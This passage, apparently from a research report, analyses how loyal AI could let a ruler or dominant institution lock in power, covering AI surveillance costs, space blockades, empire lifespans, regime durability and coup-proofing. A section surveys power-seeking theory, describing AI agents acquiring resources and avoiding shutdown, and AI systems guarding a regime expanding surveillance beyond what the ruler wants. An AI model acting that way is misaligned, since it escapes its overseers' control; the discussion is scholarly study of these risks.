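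Readers of the posts disagreed about whether three blocs would be stable. One thought that any two should be able to defeat the third. Another argued that the weaker of the two attackers would change sides before the third bloc fell, because it would otherwise be left alone with the stronger. The same fear holds the three-member junta together. AI could upset this balance too, if one bloc secretly resumed research and became stronger than the other two combined. To prevent this, all three would have to let their technology stagnate, although each would gain by cheating.

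### What a dominant institution would have to control

Finnveden and colleagues consider a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic superiority and can produce any number of reliably loyal AI systems. It tries to survive and keep its coercive power for as long as possible.

Such an institution would not need its subjects' cooperation, because loyal AI systems could run the army, the administration and the power stations. People could harm it only through active destruction, so it would have few things to prevent, starting with anyone else acquiring enough military strength to resist or destroy it. Finnveden and colleagues think it would easily notice a rival building up strong defences. If it kept copies of everything important all over the world, only worldwide destruction could stop it from rebuilding. They are least sure about hacking, since an attack on a highly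 centralised world might cause trouble everywhere at once.

The institution would also have to stop people from escaping. A group that settled in space beyond its reach could build its own civilisation and eventually become a threat. Controlling ideas would probably be unnecessary, because people with rebellious opinions couldn't overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest possible exceptions for arguments that might corrupt its AI systems and for technologies it had chosen not to use, such as more capable but less stable AI.

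Beyond that, the institution could leave people free in most of their lives and let them change its policies by voting. Its control might therefore cover the whole world but only a few parts of people's lives. This is an unusually clear account of where an expanding power might stop, but the institution it describes already has worldwide reach. It can forbid others to build weapons or better AI because it can inspect and overrule every country. A national ruler could not enforce any of these bans abroad without first gaining the same reach.

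Finnveden and colleagues therefore argue that, given loyal AI, worldwide dominance would be enough for lasting control, but they don't argue that it is necessary. If defending became much easier than attacking, a regional power could stay secure within its own borders whatever its neighbours built. However, it would have no way of keeping defence easy, because it couldn't ban its neighbours from looking for a weapon that could get through, as a globally dominant institution could, and they might spend a century looking.

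### A watcher for every person

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution could afford whatever surveillance it needed. To show this, they take a case far more extreme than they think necessary, in which a loyal AI system watches each person all the time. They assume that eight Nvidia A100 chips can do at least about as much computation as a human brain. Renting eight cost about $10 an hour in 2022, so watching one person around the clock would have cost $87,600 a year. Watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times what the world produces annually.

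| Price of computing | One watcher, per hour | One watcher, per year | Eight billion watchers, per year | Share of today's world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 price | $10 | $87,600 | $700 trillion | about 600% |
| 10 times cheaper | $1 | $8,760 | $70 trillion | about 60% |
| 100 times cheaper | $0.10 | $876 | $7 trillion | about 6% |
| 1,000 times cheaper | $0.01 | $88 | $0.7 trillion | about 0.6% |

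If computing cost a thousandth of its 2022 price, watching everyone would cost about a quarter of the world's military spending. Finnveden and colleagues say that computing has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper each decade. At those rates, a thousandfold fall in price would take about 12 to 39 years.

Rental prices have fallen slowly in recent years. In 2025 cloud companies commonly charged about $2 to $4 an hour for an H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100. Two and a half H100s do about as much computation as eight A100s, so a watcher cost $5 to $10 an hour, and watching everyone would have cost $350 trillion to $700 trillion a year. But rents also depend on demand from AI companies. A ruler with his own chip factories would pay only to make and run the chips.

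The watchers would also need electricity. Eight A100s draw about 3.2 kilowatts, so eight billion sets of them would use about seven times as much as the world now generates. No one knows how much computation it takes to match a brain, either. If a watcher needed a hundred times more than eight A100s provide, a thousandfold fall in price would still leave a bill of $70 trillion.

A ruler could spend less, since most people are asleep or doing something harmless most of the time. If a simple program did the routine watching and activated a full watcher 1% of the time, the full watchers would cost $7 trillion a year even at 2022 prices.

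It is unclear whether so much surveillance would make a regime last longer. East Germany's secret police had about one full-time employee for every 180 people, and the regime fell anyway. Caplan doubts that better surveillance of the public would have helped the totalitarian regimes of the last century, because the real threat came from secret doubters inside the ruling party. He worries more about brain scans that could expose such people, or genetic screening that could keep them out. AI enforcers would leave fewer officials whose private doubts mattered.

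Watching each person costs the same in a small country as under a world government, so a national ruler could afford to do it about as soon as a world government with equally rich people. But he could watch people only within his borders, and those most able to build weapons against him might live abroad. He would also have to watch any AI systems he didn't trust. Finnveden and colleagues warn that a watcher may not understand what a much more capable system is doing, so a dominant institution might have to ban all AI better than its own. A national ruler could impose that ban only in his own country.

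### Shutting others out of space

In an episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeWord* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also consider whether the United States could then lock its rivals out of space.

To do that by force, it would need a way to stop launches. Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, is to include interceptors in orbit. An interceptor that could hit a nuclear missile as it climbed could presumably also hit a rocket carrying satellites. The think tank FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) likens Golden Dome to Brilliant Pebbles, a Cold War design in which each satellite carried both a weapon and the sensors to aim it. People argued then about how many satellites it would take. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so only a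 few are over the right place at any moment. If one in a thousand is within range of a launch site, a country needs 10,000 in orbit to have ten ready to fire. Launching that many was hardly realistic with 1980s rockets, but cheaper launches make it easier.

Parrack and Davidson discuss how rivals could resist by jamming or hacking the satellites, firing lasers at them from the ground or attacking the launch sites. According to FPRI's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025), China has invested in anti-satellite weapons and in an orbital bombardment system that could get past defences in space. China might also attack before the interceptors were in place, for the same reasons a declining power might start a preventive war.

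The American lead is not certain to last either. The congressional U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Final Frontier* (2025) concludes that China's advances in launch, satellites and ground systems are closing the gap. RAND's *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* gives China about a 20% chance of overtaking the United States in annual launches by 2030, though it finds a larger American lead in putting many satellites on one rocket. Launch counts also matter less if one side's rockets are much bigger. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* describes Starship as the only vehicle on track to launch cheaply and often enough to put large numbers of data centres in orbit.

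Those rockets belong to SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, and Forethought notes that this might raise concerns about concentrated power. A president who wanted to decide who could reach space would first need firm control over SpaceX, his own supplier.

Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it. The United States might not need force to stay ahead, because the first country to build industry in space could take the scarce orbital slots, learn from more attempts and use material that it never had to launch from Earth. Parrack and Davidson also discuss whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

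How tight a blockade has to be depends on its purpose. In an industrial race, stopping 95% of rival launches would be nearly as good as stopping them all, but an institution meant to last forever could not let even one group of settlers through. Suppose a colony escapes with a millionth of the institution's economic strength and doubles its output every ten years, while the institution has stopped growing to stay stable. The colony catches up after 20 doublings, or about 200 years. If the institution kept growing at the same rate as the colony, the colony would never catch up, but the institution would have to cope with the changes that growth brings.

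Finnveden and colleagues point out that escape would probably stop being a danger once the institution controlled every reachable resource in space. It could then do without a permanent blockade, but it would first have to complete an expansion much larger than conquering the Earth.

### Decay without competitors

In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that a government that had shut out every rival might still decay. He compares this to what happens in large computer programs. As engineers add features, once-separate parts come to depend on one another, so each further change becomes harder, and eventually someone replaces the whole program. Hanson sees similar decay in legal codes, ageing companies and empires. Industries with many competing firms keep improving, however, because new firms can outgrow the old ones. He asks whether a world government would be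 more like an industry or a single old company.

Not all of his examples suggest that decay leads to collapse. He cites research showing that older firms grow more slowly than young ones but are no more likely to disappear. States fit his argument better. He later added a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues of hundreds of premodern states, whose risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. Lock-in would require this risk to fall steadily with age, which it did for neither firms nor states. But all these firms and states had competitors, so the evidence can't show whether decay alone would have ended them.

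Caplan had already suggested one reply, that stagnation is dangerous only while somebody else is moving ahead. In the online dialogue *A Brief Chat on World Government*, one speaker objects that governments without foreign rivals will accumulate corruption and dysfunction. That may well be true, but such a government could survive and simply be miserable to live under. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* warns that people harmed by a world government's policies could not escape by moving elsewhere.

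Decay could still bring a world government down by creating rivals inside it. If the centre became too incompetent to supervise its provinces, some might break away, as the Soviet republics did in 1991. Imperial China often had no equal among its neighbours, yet the Tang, Ming and Qing dynasties each lasted less than 300 years, and rebellion helped destroy all three. Unlike a government with loyal AI enforcers, however, these dynasties depended on soldiers and officials who could change sides.

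AI might also slow the decay. If an institution kept resetting its AI systems to a tested version, they would not accumulate changes as ordinary software does. But software also decays because the world around it changes. A government that banned all research would still face a changing climate and exhausted mines, and the longer it refused to adapt, the worse its old methods would work.

A world government could instead arrange competition within itself, for example by letting provinces try different policies and copying the best. Hanson notes in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that governments have often used competition at smaller scales while facing it themselves at larger ones. A world government would have only the competition within itself. It could dismiss a failing governor, but if it chose a bad measure of success, its provinces would compete to score well on that measure, and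 there would be no outside government whose better results could reveal the mistake.

Hanson has since come to worry more about a competent world government. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he considers futarchy, a system he invented in which people choose the goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. No national government has tried it yet. Hanson thinks a world government of any existing kind would probably not last long, but a world futarchy might do much better. If people gave it the goal of preserving itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents, he thinks it might be quite effective at preventing rivals from arising, even as humanity shrank comfortably towards extinction.

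## When further expansion costs more than it brings

A world government would have no countries left to take over, but any other state has to decide whether more territory is worth taking, since it may cost more to hold than it brings in. A ruler who keeps expanding at a loss becomes poorer and may become less safe, and so has a reason to stop.

### The best size for a country

*On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) explains the size of countries by a trade-off. A large country can spread the cost of its army, courts and embassies over more taxpayers. But its people differ more in what they want from government, so any one policy suits a smaller share of them.

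Suppose a government costs 100 units a year to run, whatever the size of the country, and its policies suit people less the further they live from the capital. In a country of n provinces, this mismatch causes a loss equivalent to n units per province on average, from nothing at the capital to 2n at the border. Adding the average province's share of the running costs, 100/n, gives a total of 100/n + n. This is lowest, at 20, when there are ten provinces, and rises to 25 if there are five or twenty.

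Alesina and Spolaore also consider a ruler who keeps the surplus for himself and has to satisfy only a share δ of his subjects. He can ignore everyone beyond the nearest δ, so he minimises 100/n + 2δn and chooses √(50/δ) provinces. He chooses ten provinces if he has to satisfy half the population, and fifty if he has to satisfy only 2%. With fifty, the average province bears a cost of 52, even before he takes anything for himself. As δ approaches zero, the number of provinces he chooses grows without limit.

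AI enforcers would reduce δ, because a ruler who had them could ignore more of his subjects. That would weaken one of the forces that have kept countries small. But AI might also make government cheaper to run, which would reduce the advantage of size. If the fixed cost fell from 100 to 25, the ruler who has to satisfy 2% of his subjects would want 25 provinces instead of 50.

The model also implies that closer economic integration leads to more and smaller countries, since a small country can buy what it doesn't make. War favours larger countries, because they can pay for bigger armies. A ruler who can import chips and has peaceful neighbours could therefore manage with a country of modest size, but export controls and threats would give him a reason to expand.

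### Overstretch

In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy uses the term "imperial overstretch" for how a state's commitments abroad can outgrow its income. The state takes on these commitments while it is richer than its rivals. When its rivals start growing faster, it has to spend more of its income defending the same commitments, which leaves less to invest, so it falls further behind. Philip II of Spain, who ruled from 1556 to 1598, received huge amounts of American silver but fought so many wars that he defaulted on his debts four times.

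The effect is slow at ordinary growth rates. If military spending holds one country's growth to 2% a year while a rival grows at 3%, the rival's economy will be about 63% larger after fifty years, assuming they start equal. The gap would widen much faster in an AI-driven economy. If one country's output doubled every twelve months and the other's every thirteen, the first country's output would be about 70% larger after ten years.

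Overstretch can bring down a state that has already stopped expanding, because its rivals' growth makes its old commitments more expensive. Kennedy thought the United States was at risk when it was spending about 6% of its output on defence. After the Cold War it cut this to about 3% and remained the strongest country. The Soviet Union also tried to retreat, letting its eastern European allies go in 1989, but it broke up two years later. Retreat is therefore safer for some states than for others, and a ruler who holds his country together by force may not dare to try it.

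### Conquests that pay only a few people

States often expand even when expansion costs them more than it brings. Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) explains this by who gains from expansion and who pays for it. Suppose three groups, perhaps the army, the navy and the arms manufacturers, each want a different campaign. Each campaign is worth 10 to the group that wants it and costs the country 15. Each of the three groups pays 2 of that cost, and the rest of the country pays 9. If the groups agree to support all three campaigns, each group gains 10 and pays 6, while the country as a whole loses 15.

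Germany before 1914 is one of Snyder's main examples. Heavy industry and the navy wanted battleships, while the great landowners wanted tariffs on imported grain. They backed each other's demands and got both. The battleships alarmed Britain and the tariffs angered Russia, so Germany made two enemies by trying to satisfy groups at home.

Such groups need to persuade other people, so they say that conquest brings security, that enemies will back down if threatened, or that an empire will collapse if it stops growing. Snyder calls these claims myths, and he thinks leaders can come to believe them or find that the public does. The claim that power must expand may therefore be popular because it is useful to people who would profit from expansion.

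Snyder compared Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, and found the worst overexpansion in Germany and Japan, where narrow groups shared power. A single ruler has more reason to consider how a war could harm the whole state, but nobody can stop him if he gets it wrong. Hitler ruled with fewer constraints than the Kaiser and overreached far more disastrously. AI enforcers might free a ruler from the generals and industrialists who push for war, but they might not improve his judgement.

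### How long empires have lasted

The political scientist Rein Taagepera measured the areas of large states in historical atlases covering 5,000 years and found that their growth often starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997), he counts how long each state stayed above half its largest stable size. The median was 130 years for the 78 states that had since fallen below that level, and only 16 states lasted 300 years or more.

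States that expanded slowly tended to last slightly longer. On average, a state stayed above half its peak size for about 25√R years, where R is the number of years it took to grow from 20% to 80% of that peak. A 25-year rise corresponds to a duration of about 125 years, and a 100-year rise to about 250. But the relationship is weak, and Taagepera warns that many of the shortest rise times are doubtful, so using it to predict how long an AI-enabled conquest would last would be rash.

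A state can survive losing most of its territory. By Taagepera's figures, Spain's territory shrank from 13.7 million square kilometres in 1810 to 0.9 million in 1830. Ferdinand VII was king when Spain lost most of its American empire, and he was still king when he died in 1833.

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) used Taagepera's data on 41 empires up to 600 CE and found that an empire's risk of collapse didn't depend on its age. The empires lasted about 220 years on average, which implies a risk of collapse of about 0.45% a year. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found the same pattern in 168 empires, which lasted an average of 298 years. At these rates, between 1% and 3.5% of empires would last a thousand years.

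Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues disagree in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023). They found that a state's risk of collapse rises steeply for about two centuries and then levels off, as Hanson noted in his argument about decay. Their main sample contained 324 states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

| Study | States | Main result |
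|---|---|---|
| Taagepera | 78 | Median of 130 years above half of peak size |
| Arbesman | 41 | Constant risk, average life about 220 years |
| Scheffer and colleagues | 324 in the main sample | Risk rises for about 200 years, then levels off |
| Ciliberti | 168 | Constant risk, average life about 298 years |

The difference matters because a constant average risk can hide ageing. Suppose half of all states have a 1% annual risk of ending and the other half 0.2%, and that no state's risk ever changes. The average starts at 0.6%. After 200 years most of the higher-risk states have ended, and the average among the survivors has fallen to 0.33%. So if the average stays constant, individual states may well be getting weaker. If it rises, as Scheffer and colleagues found, the case for ageing is stronger.

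The results also depend on what counts as an end. Scheffer and colleagues used a database that *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes as a work in progress. Its end dates can mark a complete collapse, a change of dynasty or a change in the form of government, such as Rome's from republic to empire. A ruler loses power in all of these cases, but some are closer to a change of leadership than to the end of a state. Ciliberti counts the Roman Empire as one long-lived state and the Byzantine Empire as another, but he treats every Chinese dynasty as a separate empire. Kemp's database omits the Republic of Venice, which was Machiavelli's example of a state built to last and is among Ciliberti's five longest-lived states.

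### Whether administration wears empires down

None of these lifespans shows that expansion causes collapse. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, try to connect the two. They fit one equation to the territory of 14 empires:

dx/dt = rx(1 − e^(αt)).

Here x is the empire's area, t is the number of years since its peak (negative before the peak), r sets how fast it expands, and α is the rate at which the burden of running it grows. The empire grows until the burden cancels out the gains, then shrinks. For Britain, the best-fitting α is about 7% a year. Britain's Colonial Service grew at a similar rate, from roughly 1,000 officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

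The curves fit fairly well, but this is weak evidence that expansion brought the empires down. In the equation, the burden grows with time whether the empire is large or small, so an empire that stopped expanding early would suffer just as much. The equation also has a decline built in. Roman and colleagues left out Rome and the Ottomans partly because of their long plateaus and reforms, and the Ming partly because they concentrated on consolidation. Those are the cases that could show whether an empire can stop growing and survive.

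Kemp offers another explanation in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of how societies collapse. He argues that as a small elite takes more from everyone else, its members fight over the spoils, the public grows poorer, and a few people make increasingly bad decisions. The state also tends to overexpand. A drought, epidemic or invasion that it might once have survived can then cause its collapse. Carrington (2025), in *Give Us Equality or Give Us Death?*, reports Kemp's view that our civilisation will probably destroy itself unless it becomes more equal.

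This is plausible, but inequality in ancient states is hard to measure, and it tends to grow alongside other things that could weaken them. Scheffer and colleagues list it with environmental damage, complexity and extractive institutions as possible reasons for ageing, but they can't separate these causes using their data on lifespans. Some of Kemp's mechanisms would work differently under AI. Loyal machines could replace quarrelling officers and keep a poor population from rebelling. Bad decisions by a few people would remain a danger, and those decisions would do more harm if the people making them had more power.

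### Empires with cheap administrators

Old empires may be a poor guide to how hard an AI-enabled one would be to govern. A Roman emperor waited weeks for news from distant provinces, and a governor with his own legions could declare himself emperor. An AI-enabled ruler could put copies of the same tested system in charge of every province and receive their reports immediately. If the copies stayed loyal, the ruler would have little reason to fear a governor's revolt.

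Occupation could also become much cheaper. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual says that many people consider 20 troops per thousand inhabitants the minimum needed to control a hostile population. For a country of 50 million people, that means a million troops. Forethought roughly estimates that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour today. At that rate, a million robots running day and night would cost $158 billion a year. At $1 an hour, they would cost less than $9 billion. Robots able to do a soldier's job don't exist yet, but if they become this cheap, many more conquests could bring in more than they cost.

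Earlier improvements in administration made empires larger without making them last longer. Taagepera finds that the largest states grew suddenly around 600 BCE, when the Persians began using relay stations to carry messages quickly. China later divided each province's government among three officials who watched one another. Empires grew again after 1600, as the compass and eventually the telegraph helped Europeans hold distant colonies. But the median duration of empires stayed the same. Rivals could adopt the same methods, and subjects could use better communications too. Indian nationalists, for example, organised using the telegraph, railways and newspapers that the British Empire also relied on.

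AI might break this pattern if only the ruler had it, or if it replaced the people whose disloyalty broke up earlier empires. If everybody had it, then judging by the past, empires would be larger but about as fragile as the old ones. Cheaper administration also removes a reason to stop expanding, so whether a ruler expands would depend more on what he wants.

### Hobbes on the desire for power

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gives the best-known reason to think nobody will stop expanding voluntarily. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), he attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He goes on to say that some people would be content with moderate power but seek more because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping what they have.

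Hobbes applies this to kings, who try to secure their power by laws at home and wars abroad. Once they have done so, he says, some want fame from further conquests, but others want ease and pleasure, or admiration for their skill in some art. So Hobbes thinks some secure kings would choose to keep conquering, but he doesn't claim that they must.

Hobbes adds in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* that a few people who enjoy conquest, and pursue it further than their safety requires, can force everyone else to compete. Those who would gladly stay within modest limits would not survive for long if they only defended themselves. His solution is a common authority strong enough to protect them. A ruler who had defeated all his rivals would have no such authority above him, but he would no longer need one for protection. If Hobbes is right that insecurity drives this competition, the ruler's search for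 security should weaken as the threats do, and he would need some other motive to keep expanding.

### Aims that can be satisfied

That other motive depends on how much a ruler values additional resources. Suppose he can keep 40% of the world's resources for certain, or gamble on an even chance of getting 100% or 0.1%. If every extra 1% is worth the same to him (linear utility), he takes the gamble, because it gives him 50.05% on average. A ruler who wants as many monuments or followers as possible might think this way.

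If he values every doubling of his resources equally (logarithmic utility), losing almost everything matters much more to him than gaining the other 60%. He refuses the gamble because it is worth only as much to him as a guaranteed √(100% × 0.1%), or about 3.2%. A third ruler who wanted nothing beyond the first 10% would also refuse, since he already has that much.

The last two rulers behave the same way here but differently when expansion becomes safer. Suppose each has 40% and could try to take everything, but would keep only 0.1% if he failed.

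| What the ruler wants | The even gamble | Highest risk of failure he would accept to go from 40% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra 1% is worth the same | Takes it | 60% |
| Each doubling is worth the same | Refuses | 13% |
| Nothing beyond 10% | Refuses | None |

Only caution keeps a ruler with logarithmic utility at 40%, and he will expand once AI makes conquest safe enough. The third ruler won't expand unless he thinks he needs the extra resources to protect his 10%, which is the reason Hobbes gave.

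A tiny share of the world's wealth can satisfy most desires for personal comfort. Ideological aims are often harder to satisfy, since someone who believes that everybody must live by his religion or politics will care about the last country as much as the first. It's therefore unsafe to assume that a very rich ruler will lose interest in having more.

### Bismarck's satisfied Germany

Otto von Bismarck seems to have been sincere when he called Germany satisfied after 1871. He had just fought three wars in seven years, and he judged that another would endanger what he had won. In 1888 he told an explorer who wanted more colonies that his own map of Africa lay in Europe, with Germany between Russia and France.

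Bismarck's restraint had limits. Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871, which gave France a lasting grievance. In 1884 and 1885 he acquired colonies in Africa and the Pacific, although he had long dismissed them as a waste of money. Historians still disagree about whether he did this for votes, trade or diplomatic advantage. But the territory he took didn't threaten any great power's survival, and he kept Germany out of another European war while he was in office.

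Bismarck's policy depended on his staying in office. Kaiser Wilhelm II, who came to the throne in 1888 at 29, wanted to govern for himself and forced Bismarck out in 1890. In 1897 the Kaiser's foreign secretary, Bernhard von Bülow, told the German parliament that Germany demanded its own "place in the sun". The country had become richer and stronger since 1871, and its new leaders wanted more than Bismarck had wanted.

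Other states could reasonably have believed that Bismarck wanted no further expansion and still worried about Germany, because he couldn't bind his successors. If AI could preserve a ruler's aims after his death, it could preserve his willingness to stop expanding, but it could just as easily preserve an aim that nothing would satisfy.

### Whether capable agents always want more

Some researchers, including Steve Omohundro in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to seek resources. Omohundro argued that, unless its designers prevented it, even a machine designed only to play chess would try to acquire more computing power, because that would help it play better, and to avoid being switched off, because then it couldn't play at all. If he is right, AI systems that govern on a ruler's behalf might push for expansion that the ruler doesn't want.

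Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple example, an agent reaches a fork where the left path leads to one outcome and the right path leads to a choice of three. If we choose the agent's preferences at random, its favourite outcome will be on the right three times out of four, so it will usually go right. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for many environments that are more complicated. For most goals, the best plan keeps more options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown.

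The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the broader claim in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), also by considering agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and give them more options later, but he found no general tendency to acquire resources. These results partly support Turner, but they also give an agent a reason to settle, since a war leaves much to chance.

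The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems fall well short of showing that AI systems would try to disempower humanity. Keeping a few more options open in a mathematical model is very different from taking over a country. Turner and colleagues' theorem also describes agents that pursue their goals perfectly, which trained AI systems may not do. Even if extra resources are always useful, an agent has no reason to seek them when the drawbacks of getting them outweigh the benefits.

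These objections are strong against the claim that almost any goal leads to conquest. They are less reassuring about AI systems built to keep a ruler in power, because that goal would be chosen deliberately, and more weapons, computing power and territory might all serve it. An order to make the regime as safe as possible would have no natural stopping point, since some small risk would nearly always remain.

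The ruler could instead give the systems a target that seems easier to meet, such as keeping the risk of losing power below 0.1% a year. But as Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014), a machine told to make exactly a million paperclips can never be completely sure it has counted correctly, so it might keep acquiring resources to check. A system guarding a regime could likewise keep expanding its surveillance to make sure the risk really was below 0.1%. A ruler who wanted to stop expanding would therefore also have to limit what his systems could take.

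## Institutions that limit concentrated power or make it last

A limit that a ruler sets on his own power lasts only if someone can hold him to it later, when he may want to change it. Courts, parliaments and parties sometimes do this, which can stop a powerful leader from extending his control. They can also make an autocracy more secure, because allies who know the ruler can't easily turn on them have less reason to overthrow him.

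### How long party, military and personal regimes last

Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 and sorted them mainly by who controlled policy, appointments and the security forces: a party, the officer corps, a royal family or one man. A general whom fellow officers can't restrain counts as a personal ruler. A regime ends when the group that supplies its leaders changes, so one regime can outlast several leaders. Leaders held office for about seven years on average, half as long as regimes lasted.

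About 13% of military regimes fell each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies, though there were only 19 monarchies. This classification extends an older one, which compares party and personal regimes between 1945 and 1994. The last column below assumes that the risk stays constant.

| Type of regime | Average risk of falling in five years | Equivalent risk per year | Chance of lasting 50 years |
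|---|---|---|---|
| Single party | 8% | 1.7% | 43% |
| Personal | 20% | 4.4% | 11% |
| Military | 35% | 8.3% | 1% |

The older figure for military regimes is lower partly because that classification left out regimes that lasted less than three years, most of which were military.

Military officers can give up political power and still command an army, often with better pay from a civilian government that fears them. Many care more about keeping the army united than about governing. Party officials usually lose their positions if the party falls, so they may quarrel over the leadership but rarely want the regime to end. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* argues that regular multiparty elections can strengthen a ruling party against its own dictator. A party that controls appointments can also promise ambitious people a future career more credibly than a single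 ruler can.

The risk of a single-party regime falling was not constant, however. In the five years from 1990, 26% of these regimes fell, almost twice the share in any earlier five-year period. Many had relied on support from one side in the Cold War, and their institutions couldn't replace it.

A party also makes losing office less dangerous for the leader. Geddes and her co-authors found that 69% of personal rulers went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed after losing power, compared with 37% of leaders in party regimes. If the regime gave way to democracy, the leader of a party regime had an 80% chance of avoiding all three, compared with 36% for a personal ruler. Geddes and her co-authors suggest this is another reason personal rulers start more wars. A ruler who expects to die if he loses power may gamble on a war that a ruler who expects a safe retirement would avoid.

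A ruler who replaced his party with AI enforcers would become a personal ruler in this classification. He might be much safer than past personal rulers, because fewer people could remove him. But he would have no party to protect him if he lost power, so he would have more reason to take risks if he thought he might lose it.

### Rules that bind a ruler

Tanzania and Guinea both became independent around 1960 and soon had a founding president, a single party, a legislature and regular elections. Julius Nyerere retired as president of Tanzania in 1985, handed over to a successor and left his party in power. When Guinea's Ahmed Sékou Touré died in 1984, soldiers seized power, disbanded the party, dissolved the legislature and abolished the constitution. Meng, in *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020), asks why similar institutions produced such different results.

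Formal institutions alone can't be enough to limit power or make it last, because most dictatorships have them. Between 1946 and 2008, autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87% of the time and a legislature 85% of the time, yet 44% of leadership changes were not peaceful. Meng argues that a rule binds a ruler only if it gives somebody else real power. Tanzania's constitution named the vice president as successor, and its presidents kept senior officials in post long enough to build a following. Guinea's Sékou Touré had no clear successor, kept changing his defence minister and often left the post empty.

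In Meng's account, a ruler who appoints a strong deputy gives power to someone who could overthrow him. That power also makes the ruler's promises to his allies believable, because they can rally around the deputy if the ruler breaks them. *Countering Coups*, an article on succession rules, gives one reason dictators accept this risk: an ambitious man who expects to inherit power has more to gain by waiting than by plotting, and other plotters find it harder to agree on a plan without him.

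Venice worked in a similar way. Its doge, or head of state, held office for life but swore an oath that limited his powers, and officials revised the oath after each doge died. He couldn't open letters from foreign governments without his councillors. In 1355 Doge Marin Falier plotted to make himself prince, and the Council of Ten had him beheaded. The republic lasted another four centuries, and no doge made himself a monarch in that time.

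Meng tested her argument on 46 African countries up to 2010. According to Wescott's (2021) review of the book, regimes with succession rules and stable senior appointments lasted longer, faced fewer coup attempts and were much more likely to hand over power peacefully. Term limits mattered much less, because they don't name an heir. In *Winning the Game of Thrones* (2021), Meng adds that it helps to name the vice president in particular as successor, since he has the resources to deter rivals, and that naming someone without a power base is ineffective.

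The rulers who accepted such limits were mostly weak when they took office, so initial strength doesn't explain why their regimes lasted. But powerful rival elites might have both forced the ruler to share power and held the regime together, in which case the rules contributed less to its survival than it seems.

Meng also reports, in the abstract of a talk on her research, that having a ruling party is not a strong predictor of peaceful succession. This doesn't necessarily contradict the figures on party regimes, because Geddes and her co-authors count a regime as party-based only if the party has some control over policy and appointments. Some ruling parties have little such control, such as Sékou Touré's, which mostly publicised his opinions.

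A powerful heir is also a danger to the ruler. *Last step to the throne* uses game theory to show that a ruler becomes less willing to tolerate his successor's growing power over time, but has less reason to replace the successor as his own death approaches. Conflict is therefore most likely in the middle of their relationship. A fixed order of succession could make conflict more likely, because the ruler can't choose a less threatening heir.

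A strong ruler can remove rules that limit his power, as happened in China. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues introduced fixed terms and a retirement age to prevent another dictatorship, and power later passed peacefully from one leader to the next. In 2018, when no colleague had enough power to stop him, Xi Jinping had the presidential term limit removed from the constitution, and he has since taken a third term.

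Rulers who came to power in a coup, led an independence movement or had oil money were the least likely to accept limits, according to Wescott. AI enforcers would make a ruler stronger than any of these. They would also make Meng's remedy useless, because a defence minister whose machines obey only the president has no power base. Rulers who adopted succession rules usually did so in their first year and rarely revoked them. If AI-enabled rulers are similar, the best time to impose limits on them is before they have AI enforcers.

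### Coup-proofing and weak armies

A ruler who won't share power can instead make it harder for his army to act against him. Political scientists call this coup-proofing. He may promote relatives over better officers, move commanders around before their troops become loyal to them, ban joint exercises, or create a second army to guard against the first.

In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin found that rival security forces make a coup attempt more likely to fail. But creating a new rival force raises the risk of an attempt in the following year, because officers try to stop the force while they still can. Generals who expect a robot army would have the same motive for a coup.

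Coup-proofing also makes an army worse at fighting. In a model by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, the strength of a force that fights at a distance rises with the square of its size. An army of 100 has a strength of 10,000. If the ruler splits it into two forces of 50 that can't cooperate, each has a strength of 2,500. An enemy army of only 71 can match their combined strength of 5,000 if it fights them one at a time.

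Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) describes how Saddam Hussein handled this problem. For much of Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s, he promoted officers for loyalty and kept tight control over their decisions, and his army performed badly. When Iran became a greater threat to him than his own generals, he let selected units train properly and gave capable commanders more freedom. In April 1988 these units recaptured the Faw peninsula in less than two days.

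A dictator who fears his officers has had a practical reason not to attempt difficult conquests, because dividing his forces to protect himself makes them harder to coordinate. AI enforcers that were both capable and loyal would remove that reason. If he doubted their loyalty, he might divide enforcement among several AI systems that watched one another, but this would bring back some of the coordination problems.

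### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

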